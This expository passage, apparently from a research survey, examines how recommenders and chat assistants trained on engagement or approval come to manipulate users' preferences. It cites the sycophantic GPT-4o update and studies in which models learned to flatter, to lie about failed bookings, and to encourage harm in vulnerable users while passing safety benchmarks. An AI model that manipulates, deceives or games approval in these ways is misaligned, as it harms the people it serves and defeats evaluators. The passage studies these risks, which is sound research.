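Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, built on an earlier version of this work and considered operators who want to change opinions. He gave his simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage manipulation. A validator can find such an incentive by reading the reward function. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the reward was an ordinary measure of accuracy or engagement, so reading it would not have been enough to find the incentive.

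All these researchers chose the rules for how their simulated users change, and Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their rules greatly simplify polarization. The simulations are good evidence that common learning methods can find and use such rules, but not that real people follow them or that a commercial recommender has learned to polarize anyone. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still an open question whether real recommenders trained by reinforcement learning discover harmful long-term strategies.

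### What a validator can inspect

A system's effective planning horizon may be longer than its stated one. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that always picks the video with the highest predicted *session watch time*, the total viewing that will follow in that visit. YouTube used a measure of this kind in 2016. The system looks myopic because it makes one choice at a time, but the viewing that follows a video also depends on what the system recommends next. After each round of retraining, the predictions reflect the choices of the newer, improved system, and the next version builds on those predictions.

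Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, this process converges to the policy that a system planning for the whole session would choose. They suggest treating the system's effective horizon as the longest period covered by any measure it optimizes. Prediction errors, changing conditions and extra filtering of the results may weaken the effect in practice, but nobody had yet studied by how much. A validator should therefore ask how every measure used in training is defined, and check what else the company optimizes before accepting the claim that "it only predicts the next click".

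Training can also reward a system for changing people if the score comes from clicks, purchases or ratings they give after the system has had a chance to influence them. User approval of a chat assistant's answers has the same weakness. A score based on a record of people's earlier preferences gives the system a less direct incentive to change people, though it has other problems.

The validator should then look at how the company chooses between versions. Suppose the company runs two feeds for three months on separate groups of users and keeps the one with more engagement in the final week. Because each user stays with the same feed throughout, a feed that changes people early can get more engagement from them in that week. The comparison works like the selection step in population-based training, and it can favor feeds that influence users even if each feed optimizes only for the next click.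 The validator can check how long users stayed with one version and whether the winner's advantage grew with time. A growing advantage is a reason to test whether the users have changed, but it doesn't prove influence, because the better feed may also have learned more about its users.

A validator can accidentally reward a system for making people more predictable. In the constructed example, a company that released the feed whose model better predicted that feed's users would choose the clip-heavy one. If such comparisons decide which versions are kept, behavioral validation becomes part of training and rewards the influence it was supposed to detect. The company can avoid this by comparing versions on choices that neither has shaped.

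These records can show that influencing users would increase the system's reward, but not that the system has learned to do it. To check whether it has, a validator can turn the definition of exploited tampering into a test. Engineers train the system in simulation, both with users whose tastes respond to recommendations and with users whose tastes are fixed, and compare what it recommends in the same situations. They repeat each kind of training several times because runs can also differ by chance. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system trained on fixed tastes would have no incentive to show a left-leaning user a long run of right-wing articles. A difference like that is strong evidence about the learning method, but whether the method would do the same to real users depends on how well the simulation describes how their tastes change.

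## Judging user ratings of chat assistants

Companies can judge a chat assistant by user ratings as well as by clicks and return visits. A thumbs-up looks like better evidence than a click because the user is saying that an answer was good, though the assistant may already have influenced that judgment by the time the user gives it.

### How a conversation affects its own rating

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which shoppers had to rely on a chatbot for product details. In one example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claims two do. Another chatbot, trained on ratings that simulated customers gave after learning how their choice turned out, says none do.

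In this simulation, a purchase scores −1 if it lacks what the customer needs, and buying nothing scores 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. Suppose the misled customer is 95 percent sure that a television has 8K resolution and believes it is the cheapest one that does. The customer then expects a score of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9.

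| Chatbot's answer | What the customer does | Value the customer expects when the chat ends | Value once the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of them have 8K | Buys one | 0.9 | −1 |
| None of them has 8K | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

A customer who rates the chat by what they expect to get from it will rate the false answer higher. What they want hasn't changed, since they would ask for 8K resolution both before and after the chat. The rating differs from that stated preference because it also depends on what they expect to get, which is based on what the chatbot told them.

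The timing of ratings matters too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained models to predict when users would give a thumbs-up. Users often skipped the rating when a character asked a clarifying question, then rated the concrete answer that followed, so the models came to favor long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when thanks and flattery are common. The models also relied too much on how satisfied a user had seemed earlier in the chat, so their scores reflected the latest answer less.

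### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI relied partly on user approval to train an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and to clear it for release. The update was *sycophantic*: its responses were geared to pleasing users even when that was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

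OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score their answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

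When the update was reviewed, offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets, generally looked good. Users who tried the new version in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favorable results and decided to launch because users had responded well.

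The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had shown that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its reviews, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

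The A/B test was a weak check because it measured something close to what training had rewarded. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them in a test whether or not its answers have improved. The testers gave more independent evidence, but their doubts were vague and OpenAI had no agreed way to weigh them against numbers.

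The case doesn't show that anyone's preferences shifted, let alone permanently. OpenAI reported no measurements of what users valued before and after the update, and the full release lasted only a few days. People who liked the update may have always enjoyed being agreed with. It is also unclear how much the new thumbs signal contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures. User feedback also helped reveal the problem after launch, so the case is a reason to be careful when using approval as a test, but not a reason to ignore it.

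Nie and colleagues at Meta had a comparable failure with *reward models*, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. For the twelfth version of their chat model, a reward model trained on data from ordinary users scored the new answers higher in 70.7 percent of comparisons, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. A second, trained on internal data, scored them higher in only 43.7 percent. In the later A/B test, one measure of engagement barely changed and another fell by 2.9 percent.

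The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models, or a win rate above 65 percent, as a warning. It also uses predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose training examples from candidate answers, not as a direct reward. These are sensible precautions against overfitting, but Meta's final test is still engagement over seven days, which can't show whether the characters are good for the people who talk to them.

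### Models that learn to target vulnerable users

Neither company reported what a model would learn if user approval were its only reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using other language models to play the users and rate the answers in four settings. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training.

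| Setting | What the simulated user does | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a problem, such as being tempted to use drugs | Encourage the behavior |
| Booking assistance | Asks for a booking, which fails because of an error the user can't see | Claim that it succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | Asks whether to try something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks and encourage it |
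| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In each round of training, the current model had conversations and the simulated users rated them. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky optimization then made answers like the best-rated ones more likely and answers like the worst-rated ones less likely. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

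At first, all the simulated users were *gameable*: harmful answers could win their approval. Williams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for therapy conversations, so they also ran versions in which most users rewarded good advice. The model received a short description of each user, with hints that the gameable ones were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. It did so even in a version where the gameable users weren't described as gullible.

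An average would hardly reveal this. Suppose the model gives harmful encouragement to 90 percent of gameable users and 1 percent of the others. If 2 percent of users are gameable, the overall rate is 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 1, or about 2.8 percent. A validator who sampled 100 conversations at random would expect to find about three harmful ones.

The researchers tried two ways to prevent the harm. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data didn't help much, even when they made up 75 percent of it, but it did improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm. In booking assistance, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead raised doubts about the trip, a form of deception that was harder for the second model to detect.

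Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after models were trained on user approval. In therapy conversations where 2 percent of users could be manipulated into giving approval, the trained model scored the same as the original. The benchmarks probably lacked the cues that trigger the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting conversations like those in training, which usually only the company that trained the model can do.

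These results depend on how the researchers told the simulated users to respond. In action advice, for example, users who take the harmful step have a good experience and then rate the chatbot more highly, which the researchers call unrealistic. In therapy talk, the gameable users wanted encouragement from the start, so the model exploited an existing wish rather than creating one. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce harm that doesn't show up in averages, but it doesn't measure how many real users would reward such answers.

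A later test found that the risk depends heavily on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their simulated users were gameable. They also changed the training method. Williams and colleagues had used the ten best-rated and ten worst-rated conversations of every 160, so a rare harmful answer could have a large effect if a user liked it. The new method compared five answers to the same prompt, which mainly strengthens what a model already tends to say.

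Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmful a model's answers were for gameable users than for others. Larger models had a smaller gap in therapy talk (the rank correlation between model size and this gap was −0.84, where −1 means exactly reversed order), but a larger gap in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72).

To find out why, the researchers made action advice more like therapy talk by describing the chatbot as a therapist, stating outright which users were vulnerable, and removing differences in how the two groups wrote. With all three changes, the pattern came close to that of therapy talk. Larger models seem better at heeding an explicit warning, but also better at noticing from someone's writing that they want approval.

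The models' answers before training and most safety benchmarks were poor predictors of which models would become harmful. A sycophancy benchmark was a strong predictor in action advice but not in therapy talk. The study is limited because the language model that played the users agreed poorly with a second one on how to rate answers. Half of the users were also gameable, so the results don't show whether these models would single out gameable users who made up only 2 percent of the total.

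### Approval in real conversations

Real users also approve of some conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. They looked for *disempowerment*, which they define as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that don't reflect one's own values, or acting against those values. Transcripts rarely reveal what a person truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Examples include an assistant confirming someone's belief that the government is persecuting them, judging whether a partner is "toxic", and writing romantic messages that the user sends word for word.

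A small language model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential was most common for distorted beliefs, at 0.076 percent of conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment.

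More than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard for a four-level scale, because a model could rate every mild case as moderate and still meet it. The comparison with user approval depends on the distinction between mild and moderate cases.

For that comparison, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-ups than rated conversations overall.

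The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, approval was still above the baseline, perhaps because they didn't know the belief was false. When users seemed to have made judgments or taken actions against their own values, approval was well below the baseline. This low approval is less surprising because the researchers identified these cases partly by users' expressions of regret.

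This study can't show that disempowering answers cause higher ratings. Users rated whole conversations, and we don't know how the same people would have rated more careful answers. People also choose whether to leave a rating, and those who seek validation may be more likely than others to give a thumbs-up. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model, partly because the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

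They also tested a *preference model*, which learns from human preferences to score answers and can supply the reward in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best one. The answers it picked were about as disempowering as the average answer. This preference model was less biased toward such answers than the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it didn't select against them either.

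### Checks on a favorable rating

Researchers can study how a conversation affected the rating it received by asking users about their goals before and after it. Suppose people rate how much they want to quit smoking, and the average falls from 80 to 60 out of 100 after they talk with an assistant. In a comparison group that discusses something unrelated, it falls from 80 to 78. The conversation then accounts for about 18 points of the drop, and any thumbs-up comes from people who, on average, now care less about quitting. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes experiments of this general type in Britain, the United States and India, which measured changes in beliefs and behavior on policy, finance and health.

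Asking the first question can affect the result, because some people will stick to their earlier answer to seem consistent. The method also can't separate harmful influence from good advice. Someone whose wish to try a crash diet drops by 18 points may have learned that crash diets are dangerous.

*Delayed ratings* give people time to see how things turned out. When Liang and colleagues trained the shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, simulated customers became more satisfied while the true value of their choices fell below zero. When customers saw a simulated outcome before rating, satisfaction and true value rose together. The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate, because their errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so giving customers false hopes doesn't improve its ratings. In a study with human participants, the chatbot trained this way also led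 to better choices and higher satisfaction.

Delaying a survey helps only if people eventually learn the truth. Someone who buys a television without 8K resolution will find out, but most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, and people never get a clear test of many such beliefs. The persuasion experiments described earlier suggest that much of a chatbot's effect on opinions fades within months, although some can last. Delayed surveys also miss people who have stopped using the product, and training on the later ratings can reward the assistant for influencing those too.

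*Outside judges* can catch things that users can't. A judge who sees that the booking failed will know that the assistant lied about it. Williams and colleagues point out that the assistant also usually knows nothing about the judge, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses. But outside judges may not know what the user needed. In tests on synthetic data, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that a language model acting as judge preferred answers written without the user's feedback to answers that took it into account.

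Human judges also often disagree with one another. Nie and colleagues had three people judge which of two answers was more engaging. Training a reward model seemed to have almost no effect when the researchers tested it against the verdict of one randomly chosen judge, but its accuracy rose by about four percentage points on pairs where all three judges agreed. A validator who relied on one judge per conversation could miss a real difference of this size.

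Independent judges also need access to real conversations. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* notes that outside researchers usually have to choose between analyses that AI companies publish and public data sets that overrepresent casual use. Anthropic ran a pilot in which three institutions designed their own studies of Claude usage data.

Finally, a validator can *break results down by user group*, but ratings alone may mislead. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up 75 percent of the time, while the other 20, who are vulnerable, do so 95 percent of the time because the assistant harms them by telling them what they want to hear. The overall rate is 75.4 percent, and the harmed users appear to be the most satisfied. The validator therefore needs a second measure for each group, such as delayed ratings or an outside judge's assessment of harm.

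Small groups also produce false alarms. If the 20 vulnerable users were no more approving than everyone else, 19 or more of them would still give a thumbs-up about 2 percent of the time. A validator who checked 50 groups of that size should expect about one such result by chance, and would have to confirm it on new conversations. The validator would also have trouble knowing which groups to check, since the model may be responding to something the company never recorded, such as an approval-seeking tone.

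## Choosing which preferences to judge by

People may give honest but conflicting answers when a validator asks about their goals before and after they use a system. In the smoking example, a comparison group could show how much the conversation had weakened people's wish to quit, but not whether the validator should judge the assistant by the earlier 80 or the later 60. Asking more people the same questions would make both numbers more precise but wouldn't settle which one to use.

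### One set of facts, three verdicts

Suppose people in the constructed example rate how much they value a typical report and a typical clip, from 0 to 10. People who never had a recommender give reports a 6 and clips a 4. People who have spent months on the clip-heavy feed give reports a 2 and clips an 8, and people who have spent months on the report-heavy feed give reports a 7 and clips a 3. These ratings are invented, as are the shares of clips (90 percent with the clip-heavy feed, 30 percent with the report-heavy feed and 40 percent with no recommender).

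Each group can now judge all three arrangements. To someone who never had a recommender, an average item on the clip-heavy feed is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2. The same calculation gives the other figures.

| Policy | Judged by people with no recommender (6/4) | Judged by people after the clip-heavy feed (2/8) | Judged by people after the report-heavy feed (7/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-heavy | 4.2 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
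| Report-heavy | 5.4 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| No recommender | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

If each group rates only what it has, the clip-heavy feed wins with 7.4, ahead of 5.8 for the report-heavy feed and 5.2 for no recommender. If people who never had a recommender judge all three, the report-heavy feed wins narrowly. A cautious validator might instead reject any feed that some group rates below having no recommender. Both feeds fail this test, because the first and third groups object to the clip-heavy feed and the second group objects to the report-heavy one, so only no recommender is left. Averaging the three columns doesn't help, since every row averages exactly 5.

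The comparison in which each group rates only its own feed also needs a common scale, because it compares numbers from different columns. Suppose the clip-heavy feed has led people to give higher ratings, and a validator halves the middle column to correct for this. The clip-heavy feed's score drops from 7.4 to 3.7, and the report-heavy feed wins instead, even though nobody's ranking of the three policies has changed. This kind of rescaling doesn't affect verdicts that only compare numbers within a column, such as whether any group would be worse off.

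Carroll and colleagues (2024) call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy π has the highest EU_θ(π) for every preference state θ that some policy could bring about. Here EU_θ(π) is the total value that a person in state θ would expect from π. The definition uses their Dynamic Reward MDP, a model of a person whose reward function can change. The reports-and-clips example is ambiguous because the clip-heavy feed scores highest in the middle column and the report-heavy feed scores highest in the other two. The paper assumes that every reward function is known exactly, so the ambiguity doesn't come from poor measurement.

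A single reward function that takes the person's state as an input does not avoid the problem, because it still has to give one number for a recommendation that the person would judge differently before and after seeing it. The obvious solution is to use the person's state at that moment, but over time this amounts to letting each group rate what it has.

The numbers people assign to outcomes may not be enough to decide which preferences to judge by. Carroll and colleagues reuse the four numbers from the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, in an example about Diana, who is lying tired on the couch with her phone. An AI trainer can leave her alone, which she values at 10, or nudge her to work out, which she values at −100. Once she is energized, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might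 accept a nudge for Diana, and a rule that uses only the numbers can't make that distinction.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give a system whose users change. One of their test cases, adapted from an example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), involves a person named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate the life.

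The table lists what each objective counts and what the best policy under it would do. Bob starts in his natural state, and the system has at least three steps to act. The last column applies the objectives to the three policies in the constructed example over a long period, assuming that people without a recommender would have kept their tastes.

| Objective | What counts | Bob | Derek | Reports and clips |
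|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, as the person values it at that step | Shows him conspiracies | Leaves him alone | Clip-heavy |
| Final reward | Every step, as the person values it at the end | Shows him conspiracies | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step | Clip-heavy |
| Initial reward | Every step, as the person would have valued it at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Report-heavy |
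| Natural shifts reward | Every step, as the person would have valued it by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Report-heavy |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only for policies that don't alter how the person changes | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | No recommender |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, as the person values it now | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Report-heavy, for new users |
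| Privileged reward | Every step, as one chosen state values it | Depends on the state | Depends on the state | Depends on the state |
| ParetoUD | Every state's judgment, with a veto for each | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | No recommender |

The case for *real-time reward* is that the person living through a moment should judge what it is worth. The weakness of this reward, as described earlier, is that it gives the system an incentive to turn Bob into someone who gives higher scores.

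*Final reward* uses the person's last judgment, which may be their best informed because people often understand an experience better afterward. But it ignores the person's earlier preferences. Influencing Bob therefore becomes worthwhile after one step instead of three, because the changed Bob values what happened at 100, while an unchanged Bob would have valued inaction at 10. Under this objective, the best policy for Derek is to keep him writing poetry until the last step and then let him return to his old life. His old ambition returns too, so he looks back on the poetry with approval.

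Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the usual way of training chat models, in which people rate an answer after reading it. On this view, flattery is a way to win over the rater.

### The first self and lock-in

*Initial reward* seems safer because it scores the system only by what the person wanted at the start. Later changes in the person can't raise that score, so the system would appear to have no reason to cause them.

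Derek's case shows why this reasoning fails. The system gains nothing from changing his preferences as such, but becoming a poet, which is what he wants, happens to change them. Suppose Derek values each year as a poet at 10 before he becomes one and at −10 afterwards. Nine years of poetry are then worth 90 by his original preferences and −90 by the preferences he has while living through them. The loss can be arbitrarily large, because nothing Derek feels after the start affects the score.

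Initial reward has a similar problem with clickbait. If the trusting reader from the earlier example judges all ten steps by her original values, constant clickbait scores 80 and constant news 60, even though the clickbait is worth only 26 to her as she experiences it.

The objective can also cause *lock-in*, where the system keeps someone's preferences the same when they might otherwise have changed. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, it will keep showing him conspiracies. If he then loses interest by chance, the best policy under this objective is to draw him back in, against his wishes at the time. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would have come to question them. Relearning his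 preferences periodically may not help, because someone who is locked in will ask for the same things again.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* studies lock-in mathematically. Each person has values V, a personal assistant has a model M of those values, and E stands for the values that would serve the person best under current conditions. For one person, leaving out friends and random exploration, the rules are

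change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V),

change in M = λ(V − M).

The person learns from experience at rate w, the assistant pulls them toward its picture of them with strength α, and it updates that picture at rate λ. Suppose conditions change at a steady speed v. In the long run, V and M move at that speed too. The assistant's model can keep up only if it trails the person by v/λ. This outdated picture holds the person back, so they end up trailing conditions by

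(v/w) · (1 + α/λ).

With the paper's default settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1), a person the assistant doesn't influence trails by 0.04. The lag doubles to 0.08 when α is 0.1 and reaches 0.24 when α is 0.5. The distance between the person and the assistant's model is 0.02 in all three cases, because it equals v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. A validator who compared the model with the person's current values would therefore find the same small error whether the assistant had no effect or had made the lag six times as large.

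An assistant that updates faster holds people back less, although the paper warns that rapid updating could make the system swing back and forth. These results come only from equations and simulations, and they assume that some set of values suits current conditions best. The paper doesn't claim that fitting in with one's society is always morally right.

### The person someone would have become

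Always judging by a person's initial preferences is odd because people's preferences change even without a system. *Natural shifts reward* therefore evaluates each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the system. If those preferences could have developed in several ways, it weights each possibility by its probability.

This avoids the crudest kind of lock-in, but the person's natural development may not be good for them. Left alone, Derek would keep his ambition and the trusting reader would keep her trust, so the system still pushes Derek into poetry and serves the reader clickbait. The objective also doesn't reward helping people develop better judgment than they would have reached by themselves. Someone who learned to enjoy long books only because of a good teacher would still count as someone who doesn't enjoy them.

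*Constrained real-time reward* goes further and forbids influence. It considers only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been without the system, and chooses the one that the person values most as they go along. This protects both Bob and Derek. But it also rules out welcome influence, and in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried, the only policy that met the condition was to do nothing. In the reports-and-clips example, both feeds change people's tastes, so neither is allowed.

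*Myopic reward* keeps the system from considering future rewards so that it can't plan to change anyone. But some influence raises reward immediately, as in the earlier clickbait example, and a system that looks only one step ahead is less useful for tasks that require planning.

### A chosen self, or a veto for every self

A designer who is sure which of a person's states to judge by can use *privileged reward*, which scores everything by the person's preferences in that state. There may be good reasons, for example, to trust what a person prefers when sober and rested over what they prefer when drunk late at night. Some proposals choose a state that nobody has ever been in. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of coherent extrapolated volition, for example, would rely on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

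Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could measure the preferences people would have if they made no errors. Researchers would need either a complete account of how errors distort people's choices, or people who no longer make them. In the philosopher Roderick Firth's version, the ideal judge is omniscient. Even if researchers choose well which state of a person to judge by, the person may not stay in it. If they judge by the ambitious Derek's preferences, for example, the system makes him a poet, and he stops being ambitious.

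The eighth objective, *ParetoUD*, lets every state object. Carroll and colleagues call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable state θ.

ParetoUD requires that every version of the person consider the policy at least as good as the system doing nothing, which none of the other seven objectives guarantees. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it aims for one where no other would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. The advantage is that the system may change a person without anyone having to decide which influences are legitimate.

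In the constructed example, both feeds fail the test. But suppose a fourth system leaves the share of clips at 40 percent and finds better reports and better clips, so that all ratings rise by one point. The three groups would value it at 6.2, 5.4 and 6.4, compared with 5.2, 4.4 and 5.4 for no recommender. This system passes, so a validator could approve it without deciding whose taste is right.

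Such agreement may be rare, because each additional state a person could reach adds preferences that could rule an option out. Inaction always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect ParetoUD to recommend it often in practice. They argue that robustness makes alignment trivial unless someone also says how to evaluate changes in preferences. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test is very conservative, but suggest that if only inaction passes, it may be worth asking whether to build the system at all. That question seems fair for a feed like the clip-heavy one, but less so for a teaching assistant, since a pupil can always end up wishing they had been left alone.

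### Philosophers on changing selves

One reason to distrust a preference is that the person may have formed it by settling for what was available. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the best-known example, in which a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour.

The clip-heavy users' low rating of reports could be of this kind. If the feed had almost stopped offering good reports, they might have lowered their opinion of reports to suit what they could get. A validator would then have some reason to give their rating of 2 less weight than the same rating from people who could read good reports whenever they liked.

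The argument applies far beyond feeds. Kanwal and Tran cite feminist and critical race scholarship showing that unequal power shapes what people want from work, what risks they take and how readily they obey. On this view, a preference isn't trustworthy just because no machine produced it. People without a recommender have also adapted, for example to what their friends watch or what the local library stocks. But discounting adapted preferences is also risky. Someone who can no longer run after an injury and learns to love swimming has adjusted to what is possible, but it would be insulting to treat that love as a mistake.

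*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* summarizes L. A. Paul's 2014 book as arguing that some experiences are *transformative*, meaning that they teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also change who they are. Serious illness is an example from the literature that followed. Such experiences make it hard for a validator to choose between a person's earlier and later preferences. If the validator asks people in advance which future self they would trust, their answer is partly a guess, because they don't know what the later state is like. People asked afterward do know, but they judge the experience with values it has changed.

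The paper concludes that an assistant should not anchor people to their present values, because this could prevent experiences that help them grow. That is a good reason not to treat the first column of the table as final, but it gives us little reason to trust the middle column, since months of watching short clips may change a person's tastes without teaching them much.

According to the same summary, Richard Pettigrew argues for a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), in which a rational choice uses a weighted combination of the values of one's past, present and expected future selves. For example, a woman who has never used a recommender and is choosing a feed would give weight k to her present values and 1 − k to the values she expects to have afterward.

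- The clip-heavy feed scores 4.2k + 7.4(1 − k).
- The report-heavy feed scores 5.4k + 5.8(1 − k).
- Having no recommender scores 5.2 whatever the weights.

With equal weights, the clip-heavy feed scores higher, 5.8 to 5.6. If she gives her present self more than 4/7 (about 57 percent) of the weight, the report-heavy feed scores higher. The method makes clear what she has to decide, but the answer depends on weights that can't be determined by measurement. It also requires the ratings to share a common scale, which they may not. A company that chose the weights after seeing this calculation could justify either feed.

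The approach does show that an assistant makes an extreme choice if it learns only from a person's history. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that such an assistant in effect gives all the weight to past selves and none to future ones.

### Preferences about preferences

Perhaps people can say which of their own preferences should count. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a recommender has to learn people's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves.

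Ashton and Franklin criticize methods that penalize a recommender for moving people away from a baseline. Such methods may correctly identify what the recommender caused, but some users welcome the change. If two people acquire a taste for 1970s musicals from the same feed and only one regrets it, a causal analysis would treat them alike.

A validator could ask people what they think of the tastes they have now and which tastes they would like to have. Someone who dislikes mushrooms, for example, may wish he liked them because he feels he is missing out. A person may disapprove of a taste, such as a guilty pleasure, without wanting to lose it. People also care how their tastes change. They usually approve of changing through knowledge and experience they sought out themselves, and disapprove when somebody else changes them without permission.

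If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it could ask for the user's consent before showing it. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content so that they can avoid certain reactions. A recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it inferred that a user loved 1970s musicals, the user could confirm this or dismiss it as a passing phase.

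In the constructed example, a validator could ask the clip-heavy users whether they are glad to like clips as much as they do. If most of them said they missed reading, the 7.4 in the middle column would look less impressive. It would still accurately record how much they value the feed, but by their own account they wouldn't want to value it that much.

Asking people about their meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about what to prefer, is more informative than another round of ratings. There is also some reason to expect the answers to last. Ashton and Franklin believe that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch, but probably not their wish to be healthy.

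Although meta-preferences are more stable, they can still change, and Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the main objection, which is that a recommender that had to respect meta-preferences could try to change them first. Suppose 70 percent of new users say they would hate to lose their taste for reading, but only 30 percent say so after a year of watching clips. Judged by the later answers, most users have no complaint. The validator must again choose between earlier and later judgments, now about meta-preferences. Using people's preferences about their meta-preferences raises the same problem. How easily a recommender could change meta-preferences is an open question, and the paper doesn't test the approach it proposes.

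Answers about meta-preferences can also depend on how researchers ask, as answers about ordinary preferences do. Almost anyone would be inclined to say yes to "Do you wish you read more?" A validator would probably learn more from a question that mentions what the person would have to give up, such as half an hour of clips every evening.

### Judging how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran propose judging the process by which preferences form as well as the preferences that result, an approach they call *constructive alignment*. In their view, people build their preferences partly by acting, using tools and answering questions, rather than having a finished list for a system to discover. Kanwal and Tran therefore consider influence on preferences normal and see the task as governing it.

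Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and broad values. In their scheme, the system still tries to improve the person's estimated well-being, but only by means that satisfy five constraints.

*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers. For example, a person may want to watch clips tonight but also think of herself as a reader. The constraint adds up the disagreement between layers over time and requires the total to stay below a set limit. The designer can choose to give later conflict less weight. A feed that made her crave clips without changing how she saw herself would reach the limit quickly.

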